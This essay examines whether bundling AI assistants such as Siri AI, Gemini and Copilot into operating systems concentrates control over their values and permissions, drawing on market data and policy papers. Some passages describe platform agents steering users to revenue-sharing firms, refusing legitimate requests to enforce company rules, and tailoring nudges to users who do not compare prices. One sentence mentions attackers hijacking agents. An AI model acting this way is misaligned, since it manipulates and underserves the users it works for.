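# Does bundling AI agents into operating systems concentrate control over how they behave?

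## Built-in assistants and the two kinds of control over them

An operating system is the software that runs a phone or computer and on which every other program depends. It starts apps, stores their files and passes them input from the screen, keyboard, camera and microphone. It also keeps apps separate, so a taxi app cannot read the calendar or text messages unless the system gives it access, usually after asking the phone's owner. Apple (iOS on the iPhone and macOS on the Mac), Google (Android) and Microsoft (Windows) control the systems that most people use, which makes them platform owners.

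Google, Microsoft and Apple all now ship an AI assistant with their operating systems. Google's is Gemini and Microsoft's is Copilot. Apple rebuilt its voice assistant as Siri AI for iOS 27 and the matching Mac version, both released on 14 September 2026. These assistants answer questions as chatbots do, but they can also use information on the device and, to differing degrees, take actions on it. A company that supplies the built-in assistant might steer what its users read and buy. It might also decide how much a competing assistant can do on the same device. People disagree about whether bundling gives a few companies that much control, and the answer depends on what they mean by bundling and by control.

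### Agents inside the system and agents installed on it

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, describes agents that work through an operating system's interfaces to carry out goals that a user sets. It calls the information such an agent can get about the device and the user's activity the observation space. This may be an image of the screen, a text description of it, or the code of a web page. The action space is the set of things the agent can do, such as typing and tapping, moving between screens, or calling an outside service. The model has to understand what it observes, break the task into smaller ones, and turn each into a concrete operation, such as a tap at a particular point on the screen.

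To handle the request "book me a taxi to the clinic", the agent has to find out which clinic and what time, pick a taxi firm, enter the pickup point and destination in the firm's app, and confirm the booking. A chatbot with no access to the rest of the phone would ask for the address and then explain how to order a taxi.

A built-in assistant has much of that access from the start. Apple (2026) described Siri AI, introduced in June, as an assistant that searches the user's messages, emails and photos, answers questions about what is on the screen, and takes actions across apps. It relies on an index of the user's content that stays on the device. The user opens it by voice, with the iPhone's side button or with a swipe from the top of the screen. Siri AI could therefore find the clinic's name in an old email without the user opening anything. ChatGPT and Claude, installed from the App Store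 on the same iPhone, work mainly inside their own apps.

For everyday tasks, an assistant's place in the operating system may matter more than the quality of its model. In *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, Viticci (2026) reviewed a test version of Siri AI after a month's use and found that Apple's models felt about two years behind the best. Viticci still expected Siri AI to do more for most people on their own devices than OpenAI's or Anthropic's assistants, because neither company has an operating system to build into. This is one reviewer's judgement of unfinished software.

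The gap looks narrower on desktop computers. Hu and colleagues cite Anthropic's Computer Use, which operates a person's computer directly, and Viticci credits desktop agents from Anthropic and OpenAI with changing how a whole working day goes. Claims about phones therefore need to be checked separately for PCs.

Writers also disagree about what counts as an "agent". Hu and colleagues list Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features as a whole, among their examples, while Viticci says the first Siri AI is not an agent. The disagreement is largely about how long a task has to be. Siri AI can set several timers at one command or add a recipe to a notes app, but it does not work on its own for an hour. Some of Apple's other features are closer to Viticci's idea of an agent. In a second June release, Apple (2026) described a Passwords app that signs in to websites for the user and replaces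 weak passwords after a single tap. "Built-in assistant" here covers any AI that ships with an operating system and can act in apps for the user, however short the chain of actions.

### Degrees of bundling

Bundling, which competition lawyers also call tying, means supplying one product together with another, either by default or because the first is not available separately. When applied to assistants, the word covers several different arrangements that a platform owner can use separately.

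The mildest form is preinstallation, where the assistant is already on the device when the user first switches it on. Copilot comes preinstalled on Windows 11 as an ordinary app that users can delete from the list of installed apps, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 now lets you remove Microsoft Copilot app with Group Policy* (2026). Preinstallation saves the user a download but does not stop a rival assistant from booking the taxi.

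Default status goes further, because the default assistant is the one that responds when a user who hasn't chosen an assistant presses the button or opens the box and starts talking. The new Siri app opens with Siri, and anyone who prefers ChatGPT has to switch (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). The default assistant does not always belong to the company that made the phone. Android Authority noted in November 2025 that Google's Gemini took precedence over Samsung's own assistant, Bixby, on Samsung's Galaxy phones.

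Exclusive access means that the platform owner reserves a system function for its own assistant. The iPhone's side button is a small, clear example. According to Apple's developer instructions, *Launching your voice-based conversational app from the side button of iPhone*, a rival voice assistant can open from that button only if the user is physically in Japan and has an Apple account with Japan as its region. Even then, the rival may be less convenient than Siri. *iOS 26.2*, a developer's blog post from November 2025, suggested that recording might begin only after the app had launched, so a user could not press the button and speak at once, as with Siri. Google has also reserved some Android functions for its own assistant.

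Finally, users cannot remove some bundles. Pureinfotech's *How to disable or uninstall Copilot from Windows 11* lists the Copilot app and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app as software that users can uninstall, but they can only disable the Copilot features inside Office, the Edge browser, Notepad and Outlook. In November 2025 a moderator on Microsoft's help forum told a user, Alex P, that there was no supported way to remove Copilot completely, because parts of it belonged to system features. Microsoft has since made removal somewhat easier for organisations. Its notice to administrators, *New IT admin policy* (2026), introduced a setting that uninstalls the Copilot app across an organisation's computers. The setting does not remove Microsoft 365 Copilot, which must also be present for it to work, and it applies only if the user did not install the Copilot app and nobody has opened that app for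 28 days.

A platform owner can use one of these arrangements without the others. Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* explains that Apple asks iPhone owners whether they want Siri AI when they update, and that they can decline. Yet outside Japan, Apple doesn't let other assistants use the side button. Users cannot uninstall Copilot in Notepad, but it is only a writing aid and doesn't prevent a rival assistant from doing other tasks, such as ordering a taxi. Exclusive access matters most for control over assistants. Users can get around preinstallation or a default in a minute or two, if they bother, but they cannot give a rival a function that the platform owner has withheld.

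### Values and permissions

"Control over an assistant" can also mean two things. One is control over its values, which are what it recommends, refuses, favours and treats as true or acceptable. The other is control over its permissions, which are what it can see and do on the device.

Permissions and values both affect how the assistant handles the taxi request, at different points. Suppose the user speaks at nine in the morning and has an appointment at half past ten at a clinic across town. With permission to read the calendar, the assistant can find the appointment itself instead of asking. The user has not named a taxi firm, so the assistant's values determine whether it chooses the cheapest, the nearest, the one the user took last time, or one that pays the platform owner a commission, or suggests the bus instead. They also determine whether it asks if the user needs an ambulance, or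 declines to help because the clinic offers a treatment that the company behind the assistant considers sensitive. Permissions then determine whether the assistant can open the taxi app, fill in the address and pay, and whether the user must confirm first.

The observation and action spaces in Hu and colleagues' scheme correspond closely to permissions. The scheme has no separate place for values because it defines the goal as coming from the user. But a seven-word request leaves most of the decision open. The rest has to come from the model's training, extra instructions from the platform owner or a commercial deal, and whoever supplies it has control over values.

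The model maker, the company that trains the AI model behind an assistant, may be a different firm from the platform owner, which controls permissions. TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri with Claude* (2026) describes how a programmer who goes by the name pdfu found a dormant option in Apple's new systems for plugging in other companies' models. On a Mac, pdfu told Siri to ask Claude, Anthropic's model, to create a reminder. Claude interpreted the request, but Siri created the reminder, because the Reminders app is part of the system and holds private data. If taxi orders worked the same way, Anthropic's model would choose the taxi firm and Apple's software would decide whether the order went through. The account rests on one person's tinkering, and Apple had not opened the option to users by mid-September. It is evidence that different companies can hold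 the two kinds of control in a working product, but not that Apple intends to allow this.

The two kinds of control are not fully separate, because permissions can determine choices that would otherwise depend on the model's values. On 3 November, *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reported that developers could begin testing custom Siri AI actions in their apps, with submissions to the App Store opening in spring. Suppose that by next summer one taxi firm has an approved connection and its competitor does not. Siri AI will then book with the connected firm, even if the underlying model favours neither, so whoever approves the connections has in effect made a recommendation. A biased model with no access to any taxi app does less damage, because although it can still promote the firm it favours, the user has to place the order and has a chance to look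 at the alternatives.

### What ships in late 2026

The products differ most in how far they let the user put something else in the assistant's place.

On Apple's devices the answer is mostly no. Apple runs Siri AI on a family of models it built with Google, under an agreement Google and Apple (2026) announced in January. Earlier in the year, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* relayed a Bloomberg report that users would soon be able to choose among several outside models for features such as writing help. This is apparently the option that pdfu found switched off in September. But users who want no assistant at all have long been able to turn Siri off, as MacRumors' *Turn Siri Off in iOS and macOS* describes.

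Samsung, by contrast, gives owners a choice of assistants. Its phones run Android, which has for years let owners change the default assistant in settings. Android Authority's *Here's how many AI agents Galaxy S26 series has* (2026) reports that the series comes with three: Gemini, Bixby and an assistant from the AI search company Perplexity. Bixby changes device settings on request and uses Perplexity to get answers from the web, according to Android Authority's *Samsung partners with Perplexity to make Bixby actually useful* (2026). Samsung (2026) explains how to make Perplexity the default and open it by holding the side button. Apple lets users open rival assistants this way in only one country.

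Microsoft's position is the least settled. The Next Web's *Only 3.3 per cent of users pay for Copilot* reports that Microsoft discontinued Cortana, its previous built-in assistant, and has launched a family of models called MAI to reduce its dependence on OpenAI.

**Built-in assistants on five kinds of device, 2026**

| Device | Assistant | Model behind it | Can the user replace or remove it? | Date and source |
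|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phones | Gemini | Google's Gemini models | Another app can become the default assistant; some functions stay with Gemini | June 2026, Samsung, for the default setting on a Galaxy phone |
| iPhone | Siri AI on the 15 Pro and later; the old Siri on earlier models | Apple's models, built with Google | Users can leave Siri AI off or switch to ChatGPT in the Siri app; a rival can use the side button only in Japan | June to September 2026, Apple, Mendes, TechSpot |
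| Mac | Siri AI on Macs with an M1 chip or later, and on the MacBook Neo | Apple's models, built with Google | Users can switch Siri off; the option to swap its model was still closed | June to September 2026, Apple, TechSpot |
| Windows 11 PCs | Copilot | OpenAI's models at first; Microsoft now also has its own MAI family | Users can uninstall the app, but can only disable Copilot inside Edge, Office, Notepad and Outlook | May 2026, Windows Latest; undated, Pureinfotech |
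| Samsung Galaxy S26 | Gemini, Bixby and Perplexity | Google's for Gemini; Perplexity supplies its own assistant and Bixby's web answers | Users can make Perplexity the default and give it the side button | January to June 2026, Android Authority, Samsung |

The table shows a fair amount of variety among assistants but less among the models behind them, because Google contributed to the models in four of the five rows. A count of companies therefore gives different results for assistants and for models. Google's contribution does not mean that it decides Siri's values, because Apple does its own training and sets its own rules on top.

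### The question, and three answers to it

Anyone who claims that bundling concentrates control has to say which layer they mean: the model, the assistant that the user talks to, or the system functions underneath. They also need a comparison. A hypothetical present in which the same assistants, running the same models, compete as apps with equal access to the device is a fairer comparison than the past. Comparing with the past misleads because the models have changed too. Siri and Cortana were also bundled, and Hu and colleagues attribute their modest uptake to the limits of the models of the day. If built-in assistants matter more now, better models explain part of the change, and bundling may explain little of it.

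Any claim that bundling concentrates control also has to specify which users it covers, because they do not all have the same built-in assistant. The owner of a basic iPhone 15 does not have Siri AI. At launch, iPhone owners in the European Union did not have it either, although Mac owners there did. In China, Apple held the feature back for regulatory reasons, and in November MacRumors reported that a test version of iOS 27.3 was bringing Apple Intelligence there. An office worker on a company laptop may have the Copilot that an administrator picked. The question is whether bundling puts decisions about values or about permissions into fewer hands than equal access would, and for which of these people.

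There are three competing views of bundling. The first is that it concentrates control, because a company that holds both the default and the reserved functions decides which assistant most people use and how much any other assistant can do for them. The second is that competition keeps control dispersed, because people can easily install rival assistants, use several at once and ignore a built-in one that serves them badly. The third is that security requires the platform owner to stand between outside assistants and the device, because attackers can hijack an agent that reads messages and spends money. Apple argued this in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026).

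Someone who takes the security view can accept that a few companies control permissions, and defend that arrangement. But the security argument doesn't require those companies to choose the taxi firm as well.

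## The case that bundling concentrates control

This view starts from the phone and works outwards to the AI. Pieced together from its main advocates, the argument has four premises, the last of which follows from the others:

1. People carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on that phone cannot serve them well.
2. Most people keep the assistant that the phone comes with.
3. As assistants improve, people will go through them to reach everything else, including shops, taxi firms, news, messages and other apps.
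4. The assistant's owner can therefore set terms for both sides. Users get the options that the owner allows, and firms pay or comply in order to be among them.

The economist Fiona Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, calls the mobile device the channel through which any AI service must pass to reach consumers. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), a computer scientist, a legal scholar and a philosopher, worry less in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* about who wins the market than about what the winner does to its users.

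### Platform agents and agent advocates

Kapoor and colleagues begin with intermediaries in general, meaning anyone who stands between two parties that want to deal with each other. Intermediaries differ in three ways. The first is whether the intermediary represents one side, as a lawyer does, or goes back and forth between both, as a matchmaker does. The second is whose interests it advances and how much of the deal's value it keeps. The third is how far it determines what the two sides can do together. People on a telephone call decide this almost entirely for themselves, while eBay detects and forbids users' attempts to swap contact details, so that they cannot trade elsewhere.

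In this scheme, today's large platforms are intermediaries that serve their own interests and heavily shape the interactions they mediate. A platform agent is an AI agent with the same three features, controlled by a platform company or a company that hopes to become one. An agent advocate represents only its user, and would ideally run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Kapoor and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, and real products fall in between. Siri AI keeps its index of the user's content on the device, as an advocate would, but Apple decides which apps it can act in.

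When a user asks for a taxi, a platform agent might book the firm that shares its revenue with the platform owner. An agent acting as the user's advocate would compare prices and could approach the firms directly. People can resist a self-interested platform today because they still do some of the work themselves. Someone who doubts the first result, for example, can open a second app. Once people hand the whole errand to an agent, they no longer see the alternatives.

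Kapoor and colleagues expect platform power to become more concentrated as more people use agents that a few companies, and ultimately their chief executives, control. They also expect it to grow in degree as agents handle more important matters, and in scope as agents take more kinds of action. An assistant that only sets timers gives the company that owns it little power, even if a billion people use it.

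They call this the default path. Platform companies already have users and data on how those users work. They have spent billions on AI models and want a return. They can buy smaller rivals or undercut them, and the rivals want to take the incumbents' place. Of these reasons, only the existing user base depends much on bundling. A company without an operating system can also buy a competitor or try to recoup its spending on models.

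### Alignment as a way to police users

Developers use alignment techniques to make an AI model behave as they intend. Discussions of alignment usually concern protecting people from the model, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that a company can use the same techniques to restrict what people do.

Platforms already make rules for their users and often enforce them afterward, by taking down a post or suspending an account. An agent that handles most of a person's digital business can check each request against the rules and decline before anything happens. It can also nudge users by expressing approval or disapproval of what they want. Determined users can get around these restraints, as the three authors accept, but most people will not try. A company could therefore enforce its rules on nearly everyone, whether or not the rules are legitimate.

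A platform owner that wants to discourage people from installing apps from outside its own store currently has to block the installation or show warnings. If it also controlled the user's AI assistant, it could train the assistant to say it can't help or to suggest an app from the official store. This would constrain users only if they had no other convenient way to install the app, and in 2026 they can still do it by hand. The risk grows as people lose the habit of doing such tasks themselves, or as firms stop maintaining apps and websites for human visitors.

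This is control over values, and a company does not need an operating system to have it. OpenAI, for example, can make ChatGPT refuse a request on every device where it runs. Bundling matters here mainly because it might subject more users, and less attentive ones, to the same set of refusals.

### Tipping, and the parallel with search

Scott Morton has a narrower and more urgent concern, which is that AI services could soon tip towards Google. A market tips when one firm's lead starts to reinforce itself, to the point where that firm may take nearly the whole market.

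A phone assistant depends on the operating system for a way to open it, information about what the user is doing, the ability to act in apps, and processing power. On Android, Google reserves several of these functions for Gemini. Rival assistants that lack them work less well, so fewer people use them and their developers have fewer conversations to learn from. Google, meanwhile, can use its own users' conversations to improve Gemini's training and responses. The gap in quality then widens regardless of who had the better idea. Google may also find it easier than its younger rivals to bear the costs until the service is profitable.

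Scott Morton sees Google repeating the approach that made it dominant in search. Google made its search engine the default on Android phones and paid Apple to do the same on the iPhone, arrangements that a US court found unlawful in 2024. Now Google favours Gemini on Android, and under a January agreement Apple builds its models on Google's. If the iPhone also closed to rivals, they would lose both main ways of reaching mobile users.

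She concedes that competition in AI services is arguably more robust today than competition in search was when Google signed its first exclusive contracts. She also concedes that foreclosure on Android is "not absolute", because a user can still install a rival as an ordinary app. She asks for an investigation of the Apple agreement but does not call it unlawful, because outsiders know few of its details.

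The parallel with Android is stronger than the parallel with search. In search, Google paid for its position on the iPhone and received the queries that people typed there. Under the new agreement Apple pays Google, about $1 billion a year according to press reports that Scott Morton cites. She warns against reading much into who pays whom, since Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year for search and could adjust that sum to offset Apple's payments. For tipping, though, it matters more who receives the data. She relays Apple's statement that it discards the personal data once Siri AI has used it. If that is right, conversations with Siri AI do little to improve Gemini. The agreement might still keep rivals away from iPhone users, but it would not give Google the self-reinforcing lead that it had in search.

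There is also some evidence against tipping so far. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a study summarised by the University of Maryland's business school, used worldwide app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and did not find a winner-take-all market. This is reassuring about competition among chatbots, but it bears less on Scott Morton's fear, because users don't have to download an assistant that comes with their phone, and because the data end before the Apple agreement.

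### Why memory makes leaving harder

Changing browsers is easy because the new one can usually import bookmarks, passwords and browsing history in a few minutes. By contrast, an assistant that has booked taxis for a year may have learned that its user walks slowly and needs ten extra minutes, avoids one firm after a bad ride, and wants a reminder before clinic visits but not before lunch. The user never wrote most of this down and might struggle to list it. Kapoor and colleagues call this tacit knowledge and expect it to make a general-purpose assistant harder to leave than any single website.

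Bundling can increase what a company knows about its users. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, describe a "context flywheel": each conversation or uploaded file improves the results, better results attract more use, and more use produces more data. A company that puts its assistant into several products collects data from all of them. In March, Google's *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026) announced that all US users could connect Gemini to their Gmail, Photos and YouTube accounts for free. A rival can ask new customers about their preferences, but it starts without the years of photos they may have stored with Google.

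Leaving an AI agent may also be more painful than changing browsers. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that when an agent's memory includes a user's intimate disclosures and ways of coping, leaving becomes psychologically as well as practically difficult. The paper leaves this proposition for others to test and predicts that strong rights to move one's data would weaken the effect.

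Companies have begun to make it easier to switch assistants. In *Make the switch*, Sanglaji, a product manager at Google, concedes that starting again with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting", and presents tools that bring memories and chats from other AI apps into Gemini. Android Authority noted that the user has to export the material from the old service by hand. Anthropic's version is simpler. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found that it consists of a prompt for the user to paste into the old assistant, asking for every stored memory, word for word where possible. The answer goes into Claude as text. This recovers what the old assistant recorded as a memory, but not a live connection to a mailbox, and the user cannot check that the list is complete.

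Import tools help people move to a service, not leave it. In *Beyond Provenance*, an economic model of AI memory, Chen, Qin and Lin (2026) conclude that incumbents have no reason to make memory portable voluntarily, so platforms' control of memory sustains itself. Google's import tools are consistent with this conclusion because Google trails ChatGPT in chatbots and gains when users switch to its own.

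The same model suggests a limit to lock-in, although its authors do not draw this conclusion. They assume that the personal part of someone's preferences drifts:

ω(t) = ρ · ω(t−1) + ε(t), with ρ between 0 and 1

Here ω(t) is the person's state in period t, ε(t) is a random change, and ρ measures how much of the state carries over from one period to the next. In the long run, the correlation between a record made today and the person's state k periods later is ρ to the power k. If, for illustration, 0.9 carries over each month, the correlation after a year is about 0.28. An assistant's memory of a person therefore keeps its value only while the person keeps correcting it. A new assistant would need the last few months of someone's life more than the last ten years, and people whose habits change quickly would lose the least by switching assistants.

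None of this measures how many people stay with an assistant because of its memory. The nearest evidence is Zou's (2026) *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, which reports a June survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI, recruited through an online panel. Asked why they used their main assistant, Gemini's users gave switching costs the lowest rating, 2.9 on a five-point scale. This fits poorly with the argument, since Gemini is the assistant bundled with an operating system.

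### From market share to behaviour

The premises that people carry one phone and keep its assistant are about market share. The premise that they will reach everything else through the assistant is about how much of their activity passes through it. Only the conclusion, that the owner sets the terms, is about how the assistant behaves.

The premise about the single phone is true, but it doesn't show that a person is limited to one assistant, since one phone can have five. Having a single phone does guarantee that one company decides what all five may do on it.

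So far, people mostly haven't stuck with the AI assistant that comes with their phone. In Zou's survey, 58% of users sent most of their tasks to ChatGPT, which doesn't belong to any operating system. Gemini had 25% and Copilot 4%, although 35% had used Copilot in the past month. The French competition authority's *Avis n° 26-A-05* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026) found a similar pattern worldwide. It put the joint share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 84% in May, and only Google owns an operating system. But Zou's survey came three months before Siri AI reached the public, when the iPhone's own assistant was weak, and Siri was not among the eight assistants it covered. The French authority also thinks that integration into established products makes it costly for outsiders to enter and grow, even though OpenAI and Anthropic managed it.

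The claim that people will reach everything else through an assistant is a forecast. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, AI agents sent online shops in France less than 5% of their traffic in mid-2026 and might supply nearly a quarter by 2030. Large firms can also refuse to deal with assistants. Amazon has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) lists Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* among the companies whose terms restrict automated access. A local taxi firm has no such leverage, so an assistant's owner could dictate terms to it long before doing so to Amazon.

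Control over permissions, unlike the other kind of control, hardly depends on how many people use the bundled assistant. Apple does not let rivals use the iPhone's side button outside Japan, and it could keep that rule even if nobody used Siri. ChatGPT's popularity therefore does not weaken this part of the case.

Control over an assistant's values takes more than a large market share. A large share gives a company the opportunity to slant recommendations, but doing so is safe only if users fail to notice or find it too hard to leave. The argument relies on the assistant's memory of its users to make leaving hard, and this is the part with the least measurement behind it. Market share can also affect behaviour without any bad intent. When users don't name a taxi firm, an assistant picks one by the same rule for all of them, so an assistant with most of the market makes millions of choices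 the same way. At present, that describes ChatGPT better than any built-in assistant.

### A change of owner

Kapoor and colleagues recognize this difficulty. Their definition of a platform agent includes agents from companies that only aspire to be platforms, and they name OpenAI and xAI as examples. Moure and colleagues trace OpenAI's attempts to become a platform for developers, first with plugins and then with its GPT Store, neither of which went entirely to plan. Kapoor and colleagues also admit that a company that starts out building agent advocates might later change direction, because it would face the same incentives. On their account, a person who switches from Gemini to ChatGPT may simply have replaced one platform agent with another.

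It might even leave that person more exposed. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) supports people gathering their data from many platforms and giving it to an AI agent of their choice, but warns that a single AI provider would then see all the data, when each platform had seen only part of it. It answers that people can change providers or run an open model on their own machines. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) adds that people must be able to switch without losing their personal memory, or the new agent becomes the next bottleneck.

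This explains why the remedies that Kapoor and colleagues propose go well beyond unbundling. They want broad public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns. A small company could build an advocate on a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but its supplier might later compete with it. They also want open standards for interoperability and safety, including credentials that identify who is responsible for an agent, and clearing houses that monitor transactions between agents for fraud and collusion. Finally, they want regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors, for instance by banning them from blocking agents from the screens that people use. A rule that only removed Gemini from new Android phones would not provide any of these remedies.

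Two of the three, Kolt and Lazar, wrote about the subject again in July 2026 with Pattison and others. They still fear that platforms will block outside agents and push people towards their own. They also hope that an agent able to work across many services will make switching easier and people less dependent on defaults. Both outcomes depend on whether outside agents get the permissions they need, but those permissions would not settle whose interests the agents serve.

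## The case that competition keeps control dispersed

Installing a rival assistant takes a minute or two and usually costs nothing. On the competition view, this limits what a platform owner can do with its own assistant, even if the system displays it prominently. People install the assistant they prefer, keep a second one for the jobs it does better, and stop using one that serves them badly. If Gemini began sending every taxi request to an overpriced firm, users who noticed would ask ChatGPT next time.

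Competition can discourage an assistant's owner from steering users to an expensive firm even if only some of them notice. If the assistant applies the same rule to everyone, it also steers people who compare fares, and the owner may lose more when they leave than it gains from the rest. This protection weakens if the assistant can tell who compares fares. Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to replace the broad statistical nudges of today's recommendation systems with interventions tailored to individuals. An assistant with a record of who checks fares could send only the others to the expensive firm.

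In May 2026, the European Commission was deciding how far Google must open Android to other companies' assistants. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, presented the competition view in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), in which Joseph Coniglio calls the market for AI assistants "thriving". His example is Perplexity, which got Samsung to preload its apps and let users open its assistant with a spoken phrase. This shows that phone makers, as well as users, can bring in an outside assistant. But Perplexity reached those users by being bundled, so the deal is also evidence that preinstallation is worth bargaining for. No such deal is possible on the iPhone, because Apple makes both the phone and the operating system.

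Phones also compete with each other. Scott Morton, who wants regulators to intervene, nonetheless thinks Apple could lose customers in Europe if Android phones there offer several good assistants while iPhones lack Siri AI. She also expects companies' different strategies to give people more choice, since Apple favours powerful phones that process data locally and some of its rivals sell cheaper phones that rely on the cloud. This pressure works slowly, because most people keep a phone for years and choose it for many reasons besides the assistant.

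### Use with and without an operating system

ChatGPT is the best evidence for the competition view. OpenAI launched it as a website in November 2022 and had no operating system to bundle it with. In June 2026, TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower that no app had reached a billion monthly users so quickly. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced passing a billion active users in July. Hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT when Apple began offering it as an extra inside Siri in December 2024.

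Competition has hurt OpenAI too. According to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, the company neared a billion weekly users seven months later than it had projected, after a backlash against its GPT-5 model and stronger competition slowed growth in autumn 2025. Users evidently leave, or at least stay away, when a product disappoints them.

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers by December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The subscriber count may be better evidence of preference, since many of these people pay for ChatGPT although their phone came with a free assistant. But it includes business subscriptions, for which the employer usually pays and may also choose the product. The weekly figure is less exact. OpenAI counted accounts for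 people who had logged in and browser cookies for those who had not, according to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers (cited in Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*). Someone who had two accounts, or who used two devices without logging in, could therefore be counted twice.

Many people also use ChatGPT for voice and search, where platform owners have a built-in advantage. About 250 million people a week use it by voice, and its search-like queries amount to roughly a fifth of Google's, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of figures that OpenAI's Adam Fry gave the newsletter Big Technology. The voice figure includes dictation, but it still suggests that many people will open an app to talk to an assistant even when a button on the phone would summon a different one. The search figure uses OpenAI's own definition, which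 counts each time a question leads ChatGPT to search the web. Google has not visibly lost searches as a result. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). People seem to be using ChatGPT alongside Google more than replacing one with the other.

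Gemini has also grown quickly. Its app passed a billion monthly users in October, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Monthly counts include more occasional users than weekly ones, so ChatGPT's lead is probably wider than the two totals suggest.

Gemini was catching up with ChatGPT as of early 2026. The app-data firm Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2% (Fortune, 2026). Economists often measure concentration with the HHI, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares, which ranges from near 0 for many small firms to 1 for a single firm. ChatGPT and Gemini alone contributed about 0.50 in January 2025. A year later they contributed 0.27, and the total could not have exceeded 0.36 even if one company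 had held the rest of the market.

So the market became much less concentrated, as the competition view predicts, partly because a leader without an operating system lost ground to a rival that has one. Gemini's rise may be due to better models or to its place on Android and in Google's search engine, and market shares alone cannot separate these causes. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, also grew rapidly in the same period without a phone operating system, though it had the social network X.

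### Bundled assistants that few people adopted

Microsoft has gained less from bundling. Copilot's place in Windows apparently got people to try it without making them depend on it. Zou's survey found that far more people had used Copilot in the past month than relied on it, and roughly three in ten must have used it while sending most of their tasks to another assistant. People who already use two assistants, which economists call multi-homing, can drop one without learning anything new.

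Copilot uptake is also low among businesses. Fewer than 4.5% of commercial customers of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software, pay for Copilot, according to Vivek (2026) in *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it*. *Après trois ans de matraquage, le taux d'adoption de l'assistant IA Copilot*, an article on the French developers' site Developpez.com, reports weekly use of about 1%. Both figures are for a paid office product, so they don't show how many people use the free Copilot app on Windows. Later figures may be harder to compare with these because Microsoft began merging its consumer and business Copilot apps in August, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unifies Consumer and Enterprise Copilot in Push for Single AI Platform* (2026).

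The French article adds that Microsoft raised its prices and cited its new AI features to justify the increase. A company can evidently earn money from a bundled assistant that customers ignore. Customers may have reason to complain about that, but an assistant that nobody opens doesn't influence which taxi firm they use or what they read.

**Use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, June to December 2026**

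| Assistant | Comes with an operating system? | Figure | What it counts | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No | About 1.2 billion | Weekly users; one person may count more than once | December, Faisal, Radar Digital |
| ChatGPT | No | More than 100 million | Paying subscribers, personal and business | December, Faisal |
| Gemini | Yes, Android | 1 billion | Monthly users of the Gemini app | October, Rijo |
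| Copilot | Yes, Windows | 4% | American AI users who send it most of their tasks | June, Zou |
| Copilot for Microsoft 365 | No, Microsoft sells it with its office software | Under 4.5% | Commercial customers who pay for it | July, Vivek |

Older assistants failed despite even more prominent placement. Microsoft put Cortana beside the Start button when it released Windows 10 in 2015, and withdrew the Windows app in 2023. Samsung gave Bixby its own physical button on the Galaxy S8 in 2017 and at first did not let owners reassign it. Neither assistant became the usual way to operate a computer or a phone.

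These failures show that prominent placement cannot rescue a weak product. They are weaker evidence on whether outsiders can win that placement. Microsoft replaced Cortana with Copilot, which it also bundles. Bixby lost its precedence on Samsung's Galaxy phones to Gemini, which belongs to Google, the company that controls Android. In both cases, an assistant that users didn't want gave way to one from the company that controls the operating system.

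### Why bundling might gain the owner nothing

Supporters of the competition view can also draw on an older argument about motive. From the 1950s onwards, lawyers and economists associated with the University of Chicago, later including Richard Posner and Robert Bork, argued that a monopolist usually cannot increase its profit by tying a second product to the first. They reasoned that there is only one monopoly profit, and the seller can collect all of it through the price of the first product.

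Suppose a user values a phone's operating system at 100 and an assistant at another 20. The assistant is useless without the system, and any company can supply an assistant for 5. For simplicity, the system costs nothing to make.

If the owner leaves assistants to other companies, competition drives the price of an assistant down to 5. The user gains 15 by paying 5 for an assistant worth 20, but only if they have the system. The owner can therefore charge 115 for the system, all of it profit. If the owner bundles its own assistant instead, it can charge 120 for the package but must bear the assistant's cost of 5, so its profit is again 115.

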